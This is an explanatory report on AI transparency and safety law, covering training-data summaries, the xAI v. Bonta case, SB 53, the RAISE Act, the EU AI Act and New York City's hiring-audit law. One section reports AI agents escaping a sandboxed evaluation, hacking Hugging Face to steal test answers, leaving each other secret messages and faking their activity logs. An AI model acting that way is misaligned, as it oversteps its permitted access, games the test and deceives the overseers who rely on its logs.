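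By January 2026 they had found only four labelled summaries, and they graded Microsoft's data card as well.

| Model | Organisation | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

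All five scored between 70% and 87% for transparency on the general information about the provider and model. Most other faults in the four labelled summaries were easy to fix. Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data and put the answer in the next field. Bria AI omitted its own contact details. SpeakLeash referred readers to separate papers for its public datasets, although it also named sources as specific as the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia. Microsoft left out whole parts, including the one on user data.

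Some of the grades make the summaries look more informative than they are. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data, so the company had few chances to lose marks. SpeakLeash built Bielik by further training a model from Mistral, which had published no summary, so a reader can learn about the Polish legal texts that SpeakLeash added but not about the data used to train the original model. The researchers also graded the summaries and not the datasets, so a false summary could earn an A if it was clear and complete.

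They found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027, but Blankvoort and colleagues point out that many major providers had released updated models since then. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, so the large companies may have published summaries since the count.

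Three of those six companies had already posted summaries in California. The timing of enforcement probably explains part of the difference. Another reason may be that a company can comply with AB 2013, or at least appear to, in a few paragraphs, whereas any field it skipped in the EU template would be visibly blank.

### Three reasons such laws may fail

Shen and colleagues at Stanford argue that laws on data transparency rest on three fallacies. The "specification gap" is the distance between a law's goal and the information it requires. Their levels of transparency, from lowest to highest, are a description of the data, a lookup that shows whether a particular item is in the data, access to samples, and access to the full dataset. Both laws require only descriptions. The cookery writer, the man with diabetes and the researcher all need a lookup, and checking how well the data represents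 the population would require a large random sample or the full dataset.

The Californian summaries support this argument, since none of them would settle any of the four people's questions. Google states that its data may include copyrighted material, which the cookery writer could have guessed. The argument is weaker against the EU template, because the researcher can search any public dataset that a provider names, and people can look up a website in the list of domains, though the list is incomplete.

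Their "enforcement gap" concerns whether anyone makes companies publish summaries and checks their accuracy. They use food labels as a cautionary example because advocates of AI transparency often cite such labels as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators stopped checking labels by random sampling.

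AB 2013 names no enforcement agency. The attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law for up to $2,500 per violation, but a private person would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. Developers also have a reason to stay vague, because a full list of sources could bring copyright lawsuits far more expensive than the penalty. Vagueness is riskier in the EU, where fines for model providers can reach €15 million or more. California may enforce its law more actively than Shen and colleagues expected, since its Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce it.

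Checking a summary from outside is very hard. A model can learn from a recipe without ever repeating it, so if the cookery writer questions the chatbot and gets no match, that doesn't prove the recipe wasn't in the training data. A match wouldn't prove much either. Research that Shen and colleagues cite shows that language models can reproduce a passage word for word even when it was not in their training data, by combining fragments from elsewhere.

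The "impact gap" arises if companies publish accurate summaries and nothing changes. Most people won't read them. Those who do may find no alternative, because nearly every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can get. Companies may also adapt in ways that legislators didn't intend. After the United States required labels for sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because makers risked little by over-reporting. Google similarly risks little by saying that datasets "may include" protected material, because that wording covers nearly every case.

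Shen and colleagues wrote just after AB 2013 took effect and based this last point mainly on other industries, so it remains a prediction. In one small sign to the contrary, the Apertus team confirmed the faults that Blankvoort and colleagues had found and said it would take them into account in its next summary. That would improve the summary, though not necessarily data collection.

### What a vague summary can still do

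Lawyers and journalists can learn more from these documents than the average user can. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) suggests that the summaries may give copyright plaintiffs information they have been fighting to obtain through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. The law firm also expects the summaries to help the attorney general build a record of what companies claim. If OpenAI had written that it used no personal information, a single leaked dataset could disprove the statement.

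A case against Meta illustrates how a court can test such claims. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, as training material. The plaintiffs objected, and the judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only nine. A public summary would not have listed individual issues, but even a mention of magazines could help a publisher decide whether to sue and what to demand.

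Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, adds that collection dates can reveal where a model's knowledge is out of date, and that sources can help researchers judge whether somebody could have planted harmful data. Hattingh also compares the summaries to ingredient lists, which become more useful when scientists later discover that an ingredient is toxic. The comparison holds only if the company names its specific sources, and a description like "publicly available data" is too vague to do that.

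### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. The company made three constitutional claims. It later sued Colorado too.

xAI's takings claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and xAI says its choice of datasets is a trade secret. It argues that forced publication either seizes the secret outright or damages it so badly that the state owes compensation. Hattingh knows of no successful claim of outright seizure involving trade secrets and doubts that a high-level summary would reveal a trade secret. A company can say that it filters its data without describing the filter. But xAI has a better argument about older models, because it built some of them before the law existed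 and could no longer choose to stay out of California.

xAI argues that California is violating its right to free speech by forcing it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the claim's chances depend largely on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | Speech it usually covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Speech whose content the government dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
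| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

The Fourteenth Amendment vagueness claim is that companies can't tell what the law requires. Goodwin (2026) attributes this mainly to the law being unclear about how much detail companies must provide. xAI also complained that the statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point".

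Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own only in general terms. On vagueness, he noted that xAI "seems to understand and use with ease" the word "dataset" in its own complaint, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* (2026). He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models on the market, and applied the *Central Hudson* test.

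He left open whether the law was constitutional. He thought it too early to decide whether the summaries go further than necessary, and warned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its free-speech claim later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California in the appeal. Its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about products.

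At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily for xAI, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws that require AI companies to publish information. The court can also block only part of a disclosure law. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

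### Easier to satisfy and easier to attack

The vagueness of AB 2013 helps California against xAI's takings claim but hurts it against the First Amendment claim. If OpenAI's short page is enough to comply, xAI can comply without disclosing anything valuable, which would substantially weaken its takings claim, as Sokhansanj points out. But under *Central Hudson*, the state must also show that the law directly advances its interest in informing the public. A page that general informs hardly anyone, so California makes the requirement harder to justify if it argues that such a page is enough.

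xAI has a similar difficulty. It argues both that nobody can tell what the law requires and that the law requires its trade secrets. The two claims fit together only if the danger lies in what the attorney general might demand later. That is why "but not limited to" matters so much. A company that posts three paragraphs today can't be sure that they will still be enough next year, and Judge Forrest's question was about exactly this.

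California could remove much of the uncertainty about how much companies must disclose by adopting a template like the EU's. If companies had to list the largest domains they collected data from, they would know when they had disclosed enough, and a few general paragraphs would no longer be sufficient. xAI would also have a more concrete trade secret claim, since rivals could read its list and collect data from the same sites.

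A lookup would suit the cookery writer better than either summary. She could enter her web address and find out whether her site was in the training data, and the company wouldn't have to publish its sources. The company would have to limit the number of queries, or a rival could rebuild the list by entering millions of addresses. Someone with access to the training data would also have to check that the answers were true.

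## What developers of the most capable models must publish

Three sets of rules cover what the most capable models can do and how their developers manage the dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, starts on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. All three combine disclosure with documentation, but the American laws make much more of the information public.

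### Which companies the laws cover

All three regimes use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of how capable a model is. A common estimate allows six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token of training text:

**training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, where the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the two American state laws. If the developer then spends another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶. Both state laws then apply, because they count later training too.

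| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | About 10²³ for documentation; more than 10²⁵ for systemic-risk duties |
| Yearly revenue | More than $500 million for the main duties | The same | No threshold |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
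| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, which has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026 |

The American columns follow the statutes, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. They are so similar because New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to match California's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that New York's office can write detailed rules, while California's agency has no broad power to do so. This difference could become important. The firm also warns that both laws could be prime targets of the federal campaign against state AI regulation.

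Because the threshold is based on revenue, a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but few sales could train a model as powerful as any on the market and have to publish only a basic report. That report gives the company's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. None of this concerns risk, and the start-up would not face the states' penalties for failing to publish the report, because they apply only to large developers.

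For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

### Who receives which documents

In both states, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which the company would consider a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models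 inside the company.

| Document | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public, and "in detail" | AI Office, part of the Commission; public summary only in some cases |
| Report on a new model | Public | Public | AI Office; separate documentation for authorities and business customers |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, to the new office | No equivalent regular summary |
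| Incident reports | Confidential, within 15 days | Confidential, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential reporting channel, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public will see only anonymised totals, in yearly reports that start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

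Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers to prepare technical documentation for authorities. Annex XI lists the contents, including the model's architecture, its training process, the computation used to train it and its energy consumption. Article 53(1)(b) requires separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own products. Annex XII lists what this must cover, such as the model's tasks, its licence and the types of data used in training. Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires providers to test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

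A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. Its transparency chapter contains a form for the documentation, and its safety chapter commits signatories to a safety framework and a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. By January 2026, xAI had signed only the safety chapter and Meta had refused to sign any of it, but the Act still binds both companies.

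Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if a model may pose more risk than comparable models already on the EU market. Even then, they have to publish only what the public needs to assess or reduce that risk. This is close to what Söderlund calls qualified transparency, in which limiting what outsiders see allows a regulator to see more. Such limits make sense for details that would help someone build a weapon, but they leave independent researchers reliant on what American law makes companies publish.

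### One release under all three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains the model described above and sells it in the United States and the EU in 2027. The company has signed the EU code.

| Date | Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company realises that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | No duty | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
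| 1 March | Its engineers start using the model to write code | Include any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use in the next quarterly summary | No separate summary |
| 1 June | It releases the model | Publish a report on its website | Send a safety report to the AI Office; have the documentation ready; publish the training data summary |
| 1 July | A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but nobody is hurt | No duty to report | Report to the AI Office within five days |

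The duty in March is limited, because the company must summarise "any assessment" it makes and has nothing to summarise if it makes none. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal use, but the company decides how often and how thoroughly to assess it. California also lets the company choose another reasonable schedule for the summaries, whereas in New York the office must agree to any change.

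Suppose tests before the June release find that the model gives beginners useful help with growing a dangerous virus. In its public report, the company must summarise the assessment, its results, how far outside evaluators were involved and any other steps it took under its framework. It might write: "The model reached our threshold for biological risk. We added filters, and one outside laboratory took part in testing." A reader would learn of the danger but not what the laboratory concluded. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

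The AI Office would get much more, including a justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable and any available reports from the outside evaluators. A firm that builds hospital software on the model would get the Annex XII package. It could also ask for further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, which the code gives the developer 14 days to supply.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index adds

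The laws set minimums, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what companies disclose beyond them. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it reveals how much computation it used. The third edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues published in December 2025, gave 13 companies an average of 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies were least open about training data, computation, and how people use their models after release.

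Some of the 18-point fall may come from changes in the test. The researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages are based on different sets of companies and indicators. The edition also came before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law made companies more open.

SB 53 would do little to raise the weakest scores in the index, because it does not require companies to publish their training data, their computation or figures on use. The EU's Annex XI covers the first two, but even complete documentation submitted to the AI Office would earn a company no points, because the index counts only public information.

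A high score is also a poor guide to safety. A company earns the point for disclosing a test result whether the result is reassuring or alarming, and scoring doesn't involve checking whether the result is true. IBM scored 95 because outsiders can find out a great deal about its models, but those models aren't necessarily safer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which scored in the middle of the range.

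### How a company's own policy becomes binding

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, but a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or makes such statements.

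A statement does not break the law if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a safeguard could still be liable for failing to comply.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out the law, explains that it is designed this way because developers hold most of the technical expertise and AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be out of date. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The study treats some questions as still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

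The law's obvious weakness is that each company sets its own standard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the law prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose two companies find the same biological danger in their models. The first has promised not to release such a model until two outside laboratories have approved the safeguards. The second has promised to "take all assessment results into account". Both release their models after one laboratory approves, but only the first has broken the law. A lawyer would therefore recommend the second company's vaguer wording. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" makes such wording riskier, and the state's new office could write rules on how much detail is enough.

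A company can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The report on the model would have to describe the steps the company took under the framework, which might reveal the change sooner. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, recently warned that many developers are quietly walking back their safety commitments, according to KQED. SB 53 makes it harder to do so quietly, but does not stop a company from weakening its commitments if it publishes a justification.

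Some frameworks contain the loophole from the start, in a "marginal-risk" clause that allows a company to consider releasing a less safe model if its competitors have already done so. Uuk reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories of the code that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. The AI Office has a stronger legal basis for this position than a Californian official would have, because Article 55 obliges providers to reduce systemic risks whatever their own policies contain. The code also commits signatories to set measurable limits on acceptable risk in advance, though they choose the limits themselves.

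Frameworks can affect what companies do. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Frameworks are meant to prompt this kind of pause, but it came soon after a serious security failure at the company, so the framework may not be the only reason for it.

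### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

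OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in the model. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

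The dispute depends first on what the framework means. SB 53 has no rule for how courts should interpret an unclear framework. If courts give companies the benefit of the doubt, companies have a reason to write unclearly. A clarification published on the day of release is also weak evidence of what the company had promised before.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company must also have judged the model's autonomy correctly. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had much better access to the evidence than its critics, but it also had a strong interest in the result.

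The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whether or not the complaint has merit, publication let a small group with no access to OpenAI's systems compare the framework with the safety report and point to a specific mismatch. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires companies to follow a plan they choose themselves and be honest about it.

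### A hack that fell below the reporting threshold

Incident reports should give governments information that no planned disclosure would contain. The best test of such reporting so far came in July 2026, when the model-sharing website Hugging Face revealed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not released. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with the usual filters switched off, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to OpenAI's test.

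The state's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. None of these harms had occurred.

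The fourth kind requires no harm. In Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, two lawyers work through its conditions, which New York and Illinois have copied:

| Condition | Did the hack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Possibly; the agents bypassed restrictions, but in July nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide it |
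| This did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably yes; the test was for hacking skills, not for escaping and attacking a real company |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful; the damage was limited and nobody was hurt |

Later evidence strengthens the case on the first condition. In late August, more than two weeks after the emergency office gave its view, the evaluation group METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The third condition is still the hardest, but a model that escapes, conceals its actions and attacks an outside company seems to be much of what the legislature feared when it included evading control in its definition of catastrophic risk.

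Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law requires a company to report an incident's details only if the model was deceptive and the incident signals a greater danger, but officials often can't judge either until they have those details. A report would also have contained little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualified. They would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a security failure.

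The emergency office told Mission Local in a statement that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every security breach. A broader duty could overwhelm a small agency with minor reports, and Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to sort incident information. But the agency could set unimportant reports aside, and a broader duty would let it study breaches it might otherwise not hear about. The EU code would probably have covered the hack, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if no one is injured. This is less certain because the model was unreleased, and the Act's duties mainly concern models on the market.

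California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August despite the missing report, and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had issued a subpoena in August. Subpoenas can obtain emails and test records that a short incident report would leave out. But officials have to know about an event before they can investigate it, and they knew about this one because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

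OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bonta and a state senator have gone further and introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

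### Employees as a check on published claims

Suppose the company in the example reports that it ran ten tests for biological risk when it ran only six. No outsider could discover this from the report, but a member of the testing team would know, which is why SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true, and can make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

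If a company dismisses an employee who made a report and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

The protection is strong but covers few people. It applies to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester qualifies, but an engineer on another team who saw the same six results might not, and an outside contractor would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations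 of SB 53, so "illusion" goes too far, but those employees don't get the anonymous channel or the other additions.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law. The EU extends its 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report. SB 53's own protections do not cover a tester who takes test results to a newspaper.

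## New York City's published audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has compared its results across groups within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Colorado's new law requires no such comparison, because the legislature dropped the impact assessments. California's SB 53 relies partly on employees to notice when a company's published claims are false. Local Law 144 covers only one city, but it has one of the longest records of any mandatory AI audit, since enforcement began in July 2023.

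### Which tools count, and what employers owe

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limited this second phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

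A New York employer might combine the CV tool's score with a telephone interview and a writing test. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, even though the score could still decide who gets the job. Colorado's "materially influenced" threshold is lower.

The law covers screening as well as the final hiring decision, but only for people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can therefore use an unaudited tool to search a CV database for people to invite to apply.

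| Duty | Who receives the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly bias audit | Employer | Results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two |
| Summary on the employer's website | Public | Date and source of the data, number of applicants, results for each group, number of people whose sex or race is unknown, date the employer began using the tool |
| Notice at least ten business days before use | Applicants and employees who live in the city | That the employer will use a tool, what qualifications and characteristics it assesses, how to request an alternative |
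| Information about data | The public, or applicants and employees who ask in writing | Types and sources of data, and how long the employer keeps it |

Employers can meet the notice requirement with a general notice on their careers page. Applicants can ask for an alternative, but the city's rules state that they do not require the employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates applicants' rights when it describes the notice as informing people of a right to "opt out".

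The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor can commission an audit for its customers to use. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

**impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate**

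Suppose 200 women and 100 men apply, and the tool selects 40 of the women and 30 of the men.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20 / 30 = 0.67 |
| Men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30 / 30 = 1.00 |

The tool selected more women than men, but a woman's chance of being selected was two-thirds of a man's. The Denver employer in the Colorado example would also have a ratio of 0.67.

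Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply. In one of the city's example audits, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The city's guidance says the law requires no specific action on such results, though employers must still obey other laws against discrimination. A separate agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's own anti-discrimination law.

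A strict pass mark would have its own problems, because one person's score can change a small group's ratio considerably. The 0.33 in the city's example comes from 12 women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had done so, the ratio would have been 0.44.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. This is a weak test because it can miss a gap at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit's ratio of women's rate to men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and five women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

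### How the data can hide a disparity

Employers that use the same tool can pool their data for one audit. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose a large employer and a small one share an audit:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
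| Small employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 340 of 1,100 | 320 of 1,100 | 0.94 |

The small employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.94 even though it selects women half as often as men. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

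Missing demographic data causes a similar problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them instead, the women's rate would be 95 out of 150, or 63%, which is higher than the men's 50%.

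In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, a worst case they accept is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. Employers can't guess the missing data from applicants' names, because the city bans inferred data in audits.

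Auditors can also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, they can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which would give every group similar results however biased the tool was.

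### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

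| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants. Their sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it is weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students also searched during the law's first months, when many employers may still have been looking for an auditor. But Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

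Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while the later study found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If low ratios were as rare as in the first study and fell at random, about four in ten such audits would still contain at least one. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence that most of the tools discriminate.

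Published audits may also show better results than unpublished ones. In a related interview study, auditors said that many tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report with two low ratios, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

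### Why silence proves nothing

Wright and colleagues explain the low numbers mainly by the fact that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may use it but give the score slightly less weight than the interview, or may be hiding an audit with bad results. Because outsiders can't tell these cases apart, the researchers call the result "null compliance" and refuse to describe the other 373 employers as breaking the law.

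The law could cover one employer but not another that uses the same tool, because coverage depends on how each weighs the tool's score. Applicants can't see how the score is weighed, so they have little basis for a complaint.

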